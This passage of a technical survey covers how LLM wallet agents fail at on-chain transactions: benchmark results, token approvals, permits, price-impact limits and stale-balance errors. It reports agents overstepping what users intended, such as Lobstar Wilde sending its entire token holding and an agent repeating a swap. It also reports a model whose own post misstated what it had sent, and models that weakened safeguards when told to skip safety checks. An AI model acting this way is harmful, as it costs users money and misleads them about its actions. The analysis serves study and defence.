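The formula also favours broad permissions in workflows that end with a swap or a deposit. The published rules deduct no points for an unlimited approval along the way, and such an approval can save a round if the same contract needs the token twice. Approval tasks in the single-action set, however, require the exact allowance.

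### Results

The table gives average results over the five rounds for eight of the models. A pass here means that the answer satisfied every check.

| Model | Total score, of 10,700 | Single actions passed, of 62 | Workflows passed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,236 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7,863 | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,774 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7,332 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
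| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7,033 | 22.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5,724 | 28.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5,588 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Devstral 2512 | 2,914 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced the leaders. Sonnet's first place is fairly secure, but GPT-5's total varied from 7,241 to 8,121 between rounds, so its ranking relative to Gemini 3 Pro is unreliable.

Yang and colleagues report pass rates for particular workflows across all 20 models. The workflow that approves two tokens and then carries out the action that needs them passed 56% of the time. Its usual failures were clashing nonces, wrong gas estimates and approving only one of the two tokens. The workflow that swaps, adds liquidity and stakes passed 59% of the time. Its usual failures were a wrong route or price tolerance, tokens in the wrong proportion and the wrong staking pool.

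With 100 runs of each workflow, the difference between 56% and 59% is too small to matter. The two rates are oddly close, since the first workflow needs three steps and the second needs six. If each step had the same independent chance of failing, a 56% pass rate over three steps would imply about 31% over six.

The mix of models probably explains this. Eleven of the 20 models passed at least 25 of the 45 workflows, and the other nine passed 13 or fewer. If the first group nearly always passed and the second nearly always failed, every workflow would have a pass rate around 55%, however many steps it had. Three coding models, including Devstral, scored close to zero because their answers repeatedly broke the required format, for example by omitting the line that loads the ethers.js library. These failures don't measure whether a model knows that a swap needs an approval.

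### Are single actions and workflows separate abilities?

Yang and colleagues conclude that how precisely a model performs single actions is only partly connected to how well it completes workflows. They describe Gemini 2.5 Flash as stronger at workflows and Claude Haiku 4.5 as stronger at single actions.

Sonnet passed 56% of the single actions but 91% of the workflows, which is strange because the workflows consist of such actions. The same pattern appears in individual operations. In the next table, a pass means a score of at least 60, the looser threshold that Yang and colleagues use to compare kinds of task.

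| Operation | On its own | In a workflow with its approval |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 46% | 63% |
| Adding liquidity | 30% | 50% |
| Staking | 23% | 58% |

Single actions came out lower than workflows even though the threshold is easier for them to meet. A transaction that calls the right function but has the wrong effect can score 70, while a slow workflow that reaches the right final state can score below 60.

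The gap probably reflects the help that models received more than differences between the tasks in the two columns. Only the workflows allowed queries, feedback and retries. A model that forgot an approval in a workflow could see the revert and add the missing step. In a single-action task it could send only one transaction, so a task that needed an allowance was impossible unless the test account had already granted it. Yang and colleagues list the tokens they gave the account but don't mention allowances. The flash-loan task, which needs an approval before the loan, had a pass rate of 1%.

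Thirteen of the single-action tasks also look broken. They require looking up information such as the current block number, which is far easier than staking LP tokens, yet no model reached 60 points on any of them in 1,300 runs. One possible cause is the rule that a single-action answer must be a transaction with a `to` field, which a lookup doesn't need. That can't be the whole explanation, since models passed 38% of runs on four other lookups about tokens.

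Without those thirteen tasks, Sonnet's pass rate on single actions rises from 56% to 71%. Across all the models, the rate rises from 35% to 44%, not far below the 49% for workflows.

Pan and colleagues gave models one attempt at each request, whether it was single or multi-step. With worked examples, all 16 models had lower combined scores on multi-step requests than on single ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.58 on multi-step requests and 0.70 on single ones. Without examples, six of the models did better on multi-step requests. So the large advantage for workflows in EVM-QuestBench doesn't appear when models get the same help with both kinds of request.

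Still, the help can't explain why models with similar results on single actions differ so much on workflows. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 each passed 28 single actions, but under the same rules they passed 11 and 38 workflows, respectively. The rankings of the 20 models on the two sets have a correlation of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same order), which falls to about 0.58 without the four models that earned almost no workflow points. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that a model's score on one set only partly predicts its score on the other. The models may differ in planning, using feedback or keeping to the answer format over several rounds. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks with and without feedback.

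If a request uses the step-by-step wording that Pan and colleagues criticise and names the approval, a pass shows that the model can carry out an approval, but not that it would have included one unprompted. The CAKE request is a better test because it lists the swap, the deposit and the staking but none of the approvals.

### How many failures were missing prerequisites?

Nobody can tell from the published results. Yang and colleagues list prerequisites among the common causes of failure, but they sort the runs only by outcome:

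| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored points, with no deviation from the expected result | 7,013 | 65.5% |
| Scored points, with a rounding difference | 72 | 0.7% |
| Zero: the script failed or broke the format | 1,931 | 18.0% |
| Zero: the transaction reverted | 493 | 4.6% |
| Zero: other failure | 1,191 | 11.1% |

The first row overstates success. The models' pass counts add up to about 4,380 runs that satisfied every check, or 41%. About 2,700 other runs earned points without passing.

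A missing approval could appear in several rows. It would count as a revert if it ended the run, and perhaps as "other failure" if the model gave up before the final step. If the model noticed the revert and sent the approval, the run would count as a success with a somewhat lower score. (Yang and colleagues also write that any single revert ends a workflow with zero points, which seems to conflict with their rule for counting retries.) Even if missing approvals caused all 493 reverts, those reverts would make up only 14% of the runs that scored zero. The true share of zero-score runs caused by missing approvals could be lower, or higher if many of the other failures had the same cause. Yang and colleagues have not released the models' answers or the logs, so other researchers can't count these cases.

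OpenBlock's *TxnBench* doesn't fill the gap, because its four categories of failure add up to 100% without a separate one for prerequisites.

There is little evidence about newer models. *Proof-Gated Signing* reports 20 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model, in which Haiku twice proposed a swap without an approval. So a model can still make this mistake, but 20 runs are too few to estimate how often.

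### Signed permits

Developers can also remove the separate approval transaction, so that an agent can't forget it. One way is a permit, defined in the EIP-2612 standard. The owner signs a message that names the spender, the amount and a deadline. Anyone can submit it to the token contract, which checks the signature and sets the allowance. A router that supports permits can submit the message and take the tokens in the same transaction. If that transaction reverts, the allowance is undone too, but the signed message is now public and stays usable until its deadline.

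A permit's deadline is easy to misread because it limits only when someone can submit the permit. Once someone has, the allowance lasts until the spender uses it or the owner revokes it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who tells an agent to pay a coffee merchant up to 25 USDC by Friday. The agent's wallet signs a permit that matches the request, with the merchant as spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline. Once someone submits the permit, whoever controls the merchant's key can send the 25 USDC to any address, even after Friday. In tests, the researchers carried out such a transfer 30 days after the buyer's time limit.

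Other signatures grant different powers:

| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the tokens | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, or EIP-2612 permit once submitted | Anyone the spender chooses | Used up or revoked |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed expiry time |
| Basic Permit2 transfer, usable once | Anyone the spender chooses | The signed deadline |
| ERC-3009 authorisation, usable once | Only the named recipient | The end of the signed period |

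A permit can be reasonable for a swap, because the spender is a router whose code determines where the tokens go. ERC-3009, which USDC supports, is a much better fit for a payment. An agent that signs a permit for a payment gives the merchant more power than the user intended.

Permit2, the intermediary contract in Uniswap's guide, also works with tokens that have no permit function. You et al. found that software for x402, a protocol agents use to pay for web services, can ask the wallet to sign an unlimited approval to Permit2. Another party then submits the approval and pays the gas, so the wallet needs no money for fees. This approval is safer than an unlimited one to a merchant, because Permit2 moves tokens only with a further signature from the owner. But people sometimes sign carelessly, and Speedrun Ethereum reports that phishing for such signatures caused multi-million-dollar losses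 in 2023 and 2024.

### All-or-nothing batches

The other way is to put all the steps in one transaction. A smart-contract wallet can run a list of calls in order and undo all of them if one reverts. An ordinary account can do the same once it has installed contract code under the EIP-7702 standard. The USDC swap then becomes a single batch containing an approval and a swap, and the agent can add a third call that sets the allowance back to zero. For USDT, it can start the batch with a call that resets the allowance to zero.

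Batches prevent half-finished workflows on a single chain. If the staking fails in the CAKE example, the user gets the original BNB back, less the fee. Batches also lock in the order of the steps and leave no time between the approval and the swap for the agent to crash or change its plan.

Even with batching, the agent has to include every step. If it omits the approval, the whole batch reverts, which at least leaves no partial result. The agent must also write the whole list before it knows what the first steps will produce. A swap might return slightly more CAKE than expected, and a batch with fixed amounts would leave the excess in the wallet. If the swap returns less, the next call may revert. A contract can read the actual balance between steps, but someone has to write that logic in advance. A batch also can't undo a transaction on another chain.

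EIP-7702 also adds a signature far more powerful than an approval. You et al. treat permission to install unknown code as unlimited access to the account's tokens, because the installed code acts for the account. An agent can safely write batches for wallet code its owner has already chosen, but it shouldn't choose that code itself.

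## Missing limits on price

A price limit protects a swap from executing at a bad price. Without one, the swap still goes through at whatever price the pool gives, whereas a missing prerequisite, such as an approval, would block it.

The price of a swap can get worse through slippage, when other people's trades move it between the quote and the execution, or through price impact, when the order itself moves it. Uniswap's *Price Impact vs Price Slippage* warns against confusing the two. The usual protection, a minimum output set slightly below the quote, covers only slippage.

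### How an order moves its own price

Suppose a pool holds x of the token the trader is selling and y of the token the trader wants, and the trader adds an amount a. As Pomerantz (2021), in *Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through*, explains, the exchange takes its 0.3% fee by counting only 99.7% of the incoming tokens when it calculates the payout. The payout b therefore satisfies

(x + 0.997a)(y − b) = xy,

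which gives

b = y × 0.997a / (x + 0.997a).

At the starting price, the trader would have received ay/x. Dividing b by that amount, and writing f for a/x, the order's size as a share of the reserve, gives the fraction of the starting value that the trader actually gets:

0.997 / (1 + 0.997f).

For an order equal to a tenth of the reserve, this ratio is 0.997/1.0997, or about 0.907, so the trader loses 9.3%. For an order equal to half the reserve, the trader loses 33.5%. Kumar and colleagues measured the same losses on the test exchange they built for DeFiFlowBench.

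The next table applies the formula to a pool with 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 ether.

| USDC sold | Share of the reserve | Ether at the starting price | Ether received | Loss, including the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.1994 | 0.3% |
| 125,000 | 5% | 50 | 47.48 | 5.0% |
| 250,000 | 10% | 100 | 90.66 | 9.3% |
| 1,250,000 | 50% | 500 | 332.67 | 33.5% |
| 2,500,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 499.25 | 50.1% |

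The fee accounts for nearly all of the loss on the smallest order. An agent that has made only small swaps could easily conclude that the quoted price is the market price.

After the order for 250,000 USDC, the pool's price is about 3,024 USDC per ether, while other exchanges still charge about 2,500. Anyone can then profit from the trader's loss by buying ether on those exchanges and selling it to the pool until the prices match again.

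### What a slippage limit covers

Suppose an agent gets a quote of 90.66 ether for selling 250,000 USDC, which already includes the order's price impact. The agent subtracts a tolerance of 1% and sets a minimum output of 89.75 ether. Nobody else trades in the meantime, so the pool pays 90.66 ether and the router accepts it. The slippage limit has worked as intended, but the user has lost about $23,000 compared with the starting price.

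The limit is still necessary, because without it other traders can exploit the order. Uniswap's *Pricing* describes the attack. Suppose an agent sells 50,000 USDC with a minimum output of zero, when the undisturbed pool would pay 19.55 ether. An attacker sees the pending order and buys ether ahead of it with 2.5 million USDC, which roughly quadruples the price. The agent's order then gets only 4.94 ether. The attacker sells the ether back to the pool for a profit of about 30,000 USDC, before gas. With a minimum of 19.35 ether, the agent's swap would have reverted and the attack would have failed.

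Uniswap's interface sets a default tolerance of 0.5%. Its documentation states that a swap needs an outside estimate of the fair price, which can be the current market price.

An outside price can also protect against price impact. If the agent knows that ether trades at 2,500 USDC elsewhere, it can calculate that 250,000 USDC should buy 100 ether and set the minimum at 98. The pool can supply only 90.66 ether, so the swap reverts. The calldata has the same fields as before, but the minimum now comes from the outside price. Alqithami advises agents to treat the minimum output and the choice of route as security parameters, not as conveniences.

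An agent's tools may not do this calculation. 0x runs a service that finds routes across exchanges for other companies' software. Its *Slippage, price impact, and prices*, updated in June 2026, explains that the service has a setting for slippage but none for price impact. The service will quote an order that moves the price in an illiquid market a long way, if the market can fill the whole order. Version 1 returned a price impact estimate and could block trades above a chosen threshold, but version 2 does neither. Developers who want this protection have to compare the dollar values of the two sides of the trade themselves, using prices from another source.

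### The $50 million swap

On 12 March 2026, a trader lost more than $50 million on a swap that met its slippage limit. The trader used the website of Aave, a lending service, to exchange a deposit of $50.4 million in USDT for a deposit of AAVE, Aave's token. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026), the AAVE they received was worth about $36,000.

The order went through CoW Swap, a service where competing firms propose routes. The first step of the route exchanged the USDT for 17,957 wrapped ether at a normal price. The second sent all of it to a pool that held only 17.65 wrapped ether and 331.63 AAVE, according to Rekt News' *Price Impact Kills*. That was about 1,017 times the pool's wrapped-ether reserve, and the formula gives a loss of 99.9% for a trade of that size. Aave's website displayed the same figure in a warning, and the trader ticked a box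 to accept it.

The order had a slippage tolerance of 1.21%. CoW Swap put the quote at about 329 AAVE, so the minimum was 324.94, and the trader received 327.24. As Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, pointed out, this was 0.7% better than the order required. (Grabina gave the original quote as less than 140 AAVE, but the minimum fits CoW Swap's figure.)

CoW Swap had also received quotes worth $5–6 million, but its software rejected them because of an outdated gas limit. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that the only quote to pass then set the order's limit price. Even the rejected quotes implied a loss of about 90%, because the market for AAVE was far too small for an order of this size. A tighter slippage tolerance would not have changed that.

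Aave's previous interface refused trades that lost more than about 30%, according to a former contributor quoted by Rekt News. Aave has since blocked swaps with a price impact above 25%, though users can turn the block off in their settings. In a single constant-product pool, the 25% limit still allows an order of about a third of the pool's reserve of the token being sold.

CoW Swap argued against blocking trades outright because users sometimes need to sell at a terrible price, for example when a dollar-pegged token is collapsing. This is a fair reason to let the owner of the money turn the block off, but it only weakly supports letting an agent do so, because the agent could accept the warning just as the trader did.

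### What DeFiFlowBench measured

Kumar and colleagues tested whether models include these protections without being given them. Their benchmark, DeFiFlowBench (September 2026), has 207 requests for swaps, limit orders (which wait for a target price), transfers between chains, or combinations of these. The team held out 87 requests that were written after it had fixed its own method. Of these, 75 ask for a workflow.

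Three static scores check whether a workflow from either of the two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini,

- has all the required steps and connections,
- also gives a concrete value for every required setting, and
- also includes every required protection, with a value.

The third score checks only that a protection is there, so a limit of 50% counts as much as a limit of 1%.

A separate execution check runs the trade on a local constant-product exchange with invented reserves. If the answer includes a price-impact gate, which blocks trades whose impact exceeds a threshold, the test program applies it first. A swap that goes through with an impact above 5% counts as unsafe, whether or not it had a gate. By the formula above, an order has an impact above 5% if it is larger than about 5% of the reserve.

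Kumar and colleagues tried four prompts. The first simply asked for a workflow, the second added general rules about structure and safety, and the third gave a worked example. The fourth explicitly told the model to make the workflow safe to execute. These are the results for the 75 held-out workflow requests:

| Prompt | Unsafe trades, Gemini | Unsafe trades, GPT | Passed all static checks, Gemini | Passed all static checks, GPT |
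|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19 | 14 | 3% | 0% |
| General rules | 18 | 17 | 13% | 1% |
| Worked example | 19 | 17 | 12% | 11% |
| Explicit safety instruction | 0 | 0 | 33% | 7% |

With the first three prompts, unsafe trades made up 30% to 37% of the cases where the check reached a definite result. With the plain prompt, GPT produced fewer unsafe trades than Gemini because fewer of its answers could run at all, but its share of unsafe trades was slightly higher.

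The counts also depend on the reserves the researchers chose. In a pool ten times larger, many of the same orders would have had a price impact below 5%. The results are therefore better evidence of how often the models left out the price-impact gate on a large order than of how often users would lose money on a real exchange. With the plain prompt, Gemini left out a required gate on 43 requests.

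The researchers also rewrote requests in ways that should not weaken the protections, such as making the amount 100 times larger or adding an instruction to skip the safety checks. With the plain prompt, the rewritten request weakened the protections in 15 of 32 pairs of original and rewritten requests for Gemini and 16 of 33 for GPT. Nearly all of these failures involved larger amounts or instructions to skip the checks. The explicit safety instruction reduced the failures to 4 of 30 pairs for Gemini and 2 of 28 for GPT.

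One sentence in the prompt evidently made a large difference. But each request was answered only once, and the same team wrote the requests and the method, so we don't know how well the method would work with other users' wording. Kumar and colleagues also did not test larger models, which might add a gate without a reminder.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied live agents that traded with borrowed money. The prompt required agents to state how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close their position. They did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions were the same size whether or not they did. Agents that stated the distance had their positions forcibly closed more often (5.8% against 1.2%).

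These agents were choosing leverage, not guarding against price impact, and a user setting largely determined how much leverage they chose. In DeFiFlowBench, the safety instruction led the model to write a gate, which the test program then enforced. An instruction is more likely to work if it produces a setting that other software applies than if it only asks the model to think about a risk.

### Adding limits with ordinary code

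Kumar and colleagues' own system, Koan-Safe, uses ordinary code to repair a workflow after the model drafts it, so it doesn't rely on the model to include the protections. This repair layer adds and connects any missing safety steps, then fills in default limits, including a price-impact threshold, where the draft has none. The repair takes a few millionths of a second.

To measure the layer's effect, the researchers ran the same saved drafts with and without the repairs. Each version of the system they compared produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades without the repairs and none with them. Random variation in the models' answers can't explain the difference, because both runs started from the same drafts.

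The best version combines Gemini's draft with details that a parser extracts from the request. The check counted 52 of its outcomes as "safe", but only 26 were completed trades. The gate blocked another 19, and 7 were limit orders that never filled. Blocking is the right result for an order with a large price impact, but the user still has to find another way to trade.

The same version passed all the static checks on 50 of the 75 requests with the repairs and on one without them. The layer adds the items that the score counts, which makes the gain less impressive.

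The layer also has a serious gap, because it adds a limit only where none exists. If the model has already written a price-impact threshold of 50%, the layer does not change it. By the formula above, that threshold permits an order almost as large as the pool's entire reserve.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with 36 cases that combined four trade sizes with nine thresholds, some of them missing, invalid or far too permissive. Two unsafe trades went through. The team then wrote an extension that lowers any price-impact threshold above 3% to 3%, caps slippage at 1% and replaces invalid values. On the same 36 cases, the extension completed 16 trades, blocked 20 and let no unsafe trade through. The researchers designed it after seeing the failures, so the retest shows that it works as intended but not that they have found every gap.

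Real systems can have loose limits too. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether. Software outside the model enforced a maximum slippage, but that maximum could be set anywhere from 0.10% to 50%. At 50%, a swap quoted at 0.2 ether would still go through if it paid only 0.1.

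A gate that checks each order separately can also miss a large trade that an agent splits up. Ten orders of 25,000 USDC would each lose about 1.3% against the pool's latest price, so all of them would pass a 3% gate. Unless other traders restore the price between orders, the ten together would lose about as much as a single order for 250,000 USDC.

### Thresholds without units

A model can include a limit but leave its units unclear. If the program treats a maximum price impact of `0.5` as a percentage, the limit is 0.5% and blocks all but very small orders, but if it treats the value as a fraction, the limit is 50% and blocks almost nothing. This resembles using the wrong number of decimals for a token, except that the transaction's amount is correct and only the limit is wrong.

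In DeFiFlowBench, 53 of the held-out answers had thresholds with no unit because the prompts had not specified one. Kumar and colleagues read these thresholds as percentages in their main results. When they instead read values below one as fractions, 17 outcomes changed, seven of them to unsafe trades. If any of those seven came from runs with the safety instruction or the repair layer, the zeros reported for unsafe trades in those runs hold only when the thresholds are read as percentages.

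Neither reading is right for every answer, because a model may have meant `0.5` as a percentage in one and `0.05` as a fraction in another. The researchers recommend that future tests require an explicit unit. A deployed system can do the same by accepting only whole numbers of basis points, which are hundredths of a percent. Half a percent is then `50`, and the system can reject `0.5` instead of guessing its unit. The system still needs a cap, because a model that means half a percent could write `5000` (50%).

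## Wrong beliefs about what the wallet holds or has done

An agent can encode a call correctly, get the arithmetic right and still send the wrong transaction because it is mistaken about the wallet. It may be wrong about a balance, about something it did earlier, or about whether a transaction went through. Checking the calldata won't reveal the mistake, because the calldata matches what the agent intended. The chain will reject a payment larger than the wallet's real balance, but many of these mistakes trigger no error.

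### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave its entire holding of a token, worth about $450,000 at the market price, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, and given it a wallet on the Solana blockchain holding $50,000. Other people then created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and sent the wallet 5% of the supply.

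In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the transfer to a crash. The agent's conversation contained a tool call with a name more than 200 characters long, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files, then summarises the conversation. The crash came before this happened. When Pash triggered the summary by hand, it failed with the same error, so Pash had to start a new session.

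The agent's files survived, including descriptions of its personality and tools. But it had never written down that it held 5% of the LOBSTAR supply, so that knowledge disappeared with the conversation. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. From them it recovered a habit of buying a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR and giving the tokens to people who begged for money online. The transfer then happened in four steps:

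1. A user asked for 4 SOL, Solana's native currency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment.
2. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR.
3. It read its balance, which was 52 million tokens.
4. It took the whole balance for the purchase and sent all of it.

The agent was wrong about where the tokens came from. The balance it read was correct and up to date, so checking the chain again would not have helped. At the market price, $300 bought about 35,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a percent of what the agent sent. It could have avoided the mistake by also reading the balance before the purchase and sending only the difference, or by taking the amount from the purchase record.

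### Was it a decimal error?

Some press reports gave a different explanation. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000. The article attributes this account to PANews, which cited The Block, and gives no evidence of what the agent intended.

A decimal error seems plausible at first. SOL has 9 decimals and many Solana tokens have 6, so confusing the two would multiply an amount by exactly 1,000. The supposed target of 52,439 tokens is also about the right size, since it was worth between $250 and $450, depending on which report's valuation is used.

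But the agent sent its whole balance. A decimal error would do that only if the intended amount were exactly a thousandth of the balance, which would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, somebody got the "intended" figure by dividing the amount sent by 1,000. Pash's explanation accounts for the full transfer without that coincidence.

Pash's account still rests mainly on Pash's word. The post quotes the error message from the crash but not the log of the transfer. The agent's own explanation is little help, since it posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" and had sent its entire holdings, according to *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026). The loss of its entire holdings fits Pash's account, but the request was for 4 SOL, not $4.

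The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* gives a third explanation, in AI-generated text, that the agent misread the request. It cites nothing to support this, and if the agent bought about $300 of tokens, the agent had understood the request well enough. Godbole also reports suspicions of a publicity stunt. The token's price rose 32% in a day, which gives a possible motive but doesn't show that anyone staged the transfer.

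The $450,000 figure is a paper value, the number of tokens times the latest price. Onchain data in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* show that the recipient sold within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000, or about 91% less. By the constant-product formula, an order ten times the size of a pool's reserve of the token would lose about the same share of its paper value. The agent would have faced the same thin market if it had sold everything that quickly, so $450,000 overstates what the mistake cost.

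### Stale balances

An agent can also rely on an outdated balance. Wallet software often gets balances from an indexer, a service that copies data from the chain into a searchable database and can fall behind. The agent itself may reuse a balance from earlier in its conversation.

If an agent relies on an old balance that is too high, an attempt to spend all of it reverts. Other instructions go through with the wrong amount and no error. Suppose a user holding 100 BNB sends away 60 and then asks the agent to transfer 15% of what is left. If it uses the old balance, the agent sends 15 BNB instead of 6. An old balance that is too low can cause an unnecessary purchase. For example, an agent that has to keep 0.5 ether in the wallet for fees may buy ether twice because the balance it uses doesn't yet include the first purchase.

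The remedy is to read the balance from the chain just before signing. For a token, the agent calls the contract's `balanceOf` function through a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the chain and relays transactions to it. Nodes can lag too, but an indexer adds another delay.

### Failures in a deployed wallet agent

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) provides the best record of such mistakes in real use. It describes a wallet agent that went into use in April 2026 and by August had carried out 108 write operations, meaning actions that change something on a chain or an exchange. The operations started on eight chains, most often Ethereum (35) and Base (29), and included 35 trades on exchanges and prediction markets, 27 transfers between chains, 16 swaps and 12 ordinary transfers.

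Yin sorts the failures seen while building and running the system into nine classes:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Phantom success | A node returns an identifier for a transaction that never reaches the chain |
| Phantom failure | A transaction goes through, but the software stops looking for it too soon |
| Skipped confirmation | The software reads the text "false" as true and treats an unconfirmed transaction as confirmed |
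| Wrong wallet | The agent chooses a wallet that doesn't hold the money |
| No route | No single service can move the token between the two chains |
| Slow indexer | The reported balance is out of date |
| Stale context | The agent repeats a conclusion that is no longer true |
| Half-completed action | An exchange cancels an old order but rejects its replacement, although it promises to do both or neither |
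| Duplicate delivery | Another service sends the same request twice, and the agent carries it out twice |

Seven of the nine involve a mistaken belief about a balance, an earlier event or an outcome. The exceptions are the skipped confirmation and the missing route. None of the nine is an error in calldata or decimals, presumably because ordinary code builds this system's transactions.

The stale context class is closest to Lobstar Wilde's mistake, although Lobstar Wilde lost a fact it needed rather than keeping one it should have rechecked. In Yin's example, the agent concluded that the user had no account on Hyperliquid, an exchange, and kept saying so after the problem behind that conclusion had been fixed.

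We can't tell from the record how common these failures are, because it counts only operations that went through and Yin doesn't report how many times each failure occurred. The transactions came from the operator's own wallets, and Yin withholds their identifiers for privacy, so outsiders can't check them.

On 30 April 2026, an agent trading real money ordered its daily swap of 200 USDT for bitcoin. The swap went through, but the software that signs and sends transactions reported a failure. The agent tried again, and the second swap executed three minutes after the first, bringing the total to 400 USDT. The developers had already fixed the signing software after a near miss, but the agent still assumed that a reported failure meant the swap had not happened.

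The user at least got bitcoin for the second 200 USDT and could sell it to recover the money, less fees and any change in price. Someone whose agent pays Alice twice gets nothing for the second payment.

Yin's remedy is to check that the first transaction had no effect before sending another. If the software can't find a transaction within 12 seconds, it now reports the outcome as uncertain, not as a failure. Yin reports no duplicates in 87 runs of the scheduled purchase, apparently all after the fix. But only 28 of those runs ended in success, and another 28 stopped and left the decision to the user. (The paper also tests its safety rules on adversarial prompts, which belongs with checks before signing.)

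### How one payment becomes two

Suppose an agent has to send Alice 5 USDC on Ethereum, and the wallet's next nonce, or transaction number, is 7.

1. The wallet software signs a payment with number 7 and sends it to a node.
2. The node passes the payment on, but its reply gets lost or arrives after the software has stopped waiting.
3. The software reports a failure.
4. The agent orders the payment again.
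5. The software asks for the next free number, gets 8 and signs a new payment.
6. Both payments execute, and Alice receives 10 USDC.

The network has no reason to reject the second payment, because it has a different number.

A careful agent would look for the first payment before step 4, but it can still miss it. Providers often spread requests over a pool of nodes, and if the agent's query reaches one that is a few blocks behind, the payment won't appear and Alice's balance won't have changed. If the software's next request then reaches an up-to-date node, it gets the number 8 and pays Alice again. The agent would have been safer if the lagging node had answered both requests, because that node would have returned the number 7 again, and only one transaction with that number can execute.

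This suggests the simplest protection, which is to retry with the same number:

| First payment | Retry with number 7 | Retry with number 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Already executed | The network rejects it | Alice gets a second payment |
| Still pending | It replaces the first if its fees are high enough; otherwise the node rejects it | Alice gets both payments |
| Lost | Alice gets one payment | It waits until another transaction uses number 7 |

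With number 7, Alice can't receive two payments in any of the three cases. Chainstack's *Ethereum nonce management* (2026) explains that a replacement must raise both of the transaction's fee limits by at least 10%. The software can also send the original signed transaction again, which is safe because it is the same transaction.

This works only if the software records which number belongs to which payment and the record survives a crash. Chainstack recommends keeping the next number in durable storage. If the only record is in the model's conversation, losing the session, as Lobstar Wilde did, would erase it.

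Reusing a number by accident causes the opposite problem. If two parts of a program ask for the next number at the same moment, one to pay Alice and the other to pay Bob, both can get 7. One payment then replaces the other or fails, and the agent may think it has paid both people. An agent that asks a node for each number can also get a used one when it sends transactions one after another. QuickNode's *Fixing Nonce Issues on Base Network* shows the reported count on Base going from 3 back to 2 because nodes had different pending transactions in their caches. To avoid these problems, Chainstack advises keeping one counter per account and giving out numbers one at a time.

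Solana's transactions instead expire, so that validators need to check only recent ones for repeats, as Solana's *Transaction Confirmation & Expiration* explains. Each transaction refers to a recent block and stops being valid after 150 blocks, about 80 seconds. If an agent signs the payment again with a newer block, it creates a different transaction, and *Retrying Transactions* warns that the network may accept both if the first hasn't expired. The safe order is to wait for the first to expire, check that it didn't execute, and only then sign another.

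### Idempotency keys

A nonce protects against duplicates only after the wallet software has matched the retry to the original payment. The agent can help the software do this by attaching an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever the agent repeats a request, such as `invoice-381` for the payment to Alice. When the software receives the same label again, it returns the result of the first request or resends that transaction instead of creating a new one.

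The label has to identify the purpose of the payment. If the software builds the label from the recipient and the amount, it may block a second payment of 5 USDC that the user wants to make.

Yin's system uses a related method for requests from other services. On 1 May 2026, an outside service asked it to rebalance a portfolio. The system started work, but an intermediary server returned an error, and the service sent the identical request eight seconds later. The developers then added a filter that recognises a repeated request from the same sender within 30 seconds and returns the original response. The system still treats later repeats as new requests.

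### Tests of verified tool calls

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested whether a software wrapper around an agent's tools can prevent duplicate actions. When a call's result is unclear, the wrapper checks whether the action took effect. It repeats the call, with an idempotency key, only if the check finds that it didn't.

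They ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. Some calls timed out after they had been sent, some changes took time to become visible, and some actions were only partly completed or conflicted with other changes. Timeouts had a probability of 5% at the low fault level, 20% at the medium level and 35% at the high level. Each row compares 25 runs without the wrapper and 25 with it:

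| Task | Faults | Success, without / with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without / with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% |

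The wrapper clearly helped, but the comparison overstates how much. In the runs without it, the model was prompted to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the table doesn't show how the model would behave by default. The success rates are also inflated. At the high fault level, every customer run with the wrapper was counted as a success, even though a fifth of them contained a duplicate.

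The researchers don't explain the remaining duplicates. A check that reads old data could cause some of them. Another possible cause is that the key depends partly on the time, so a retry in the next time period would get a new key and look like a new request.

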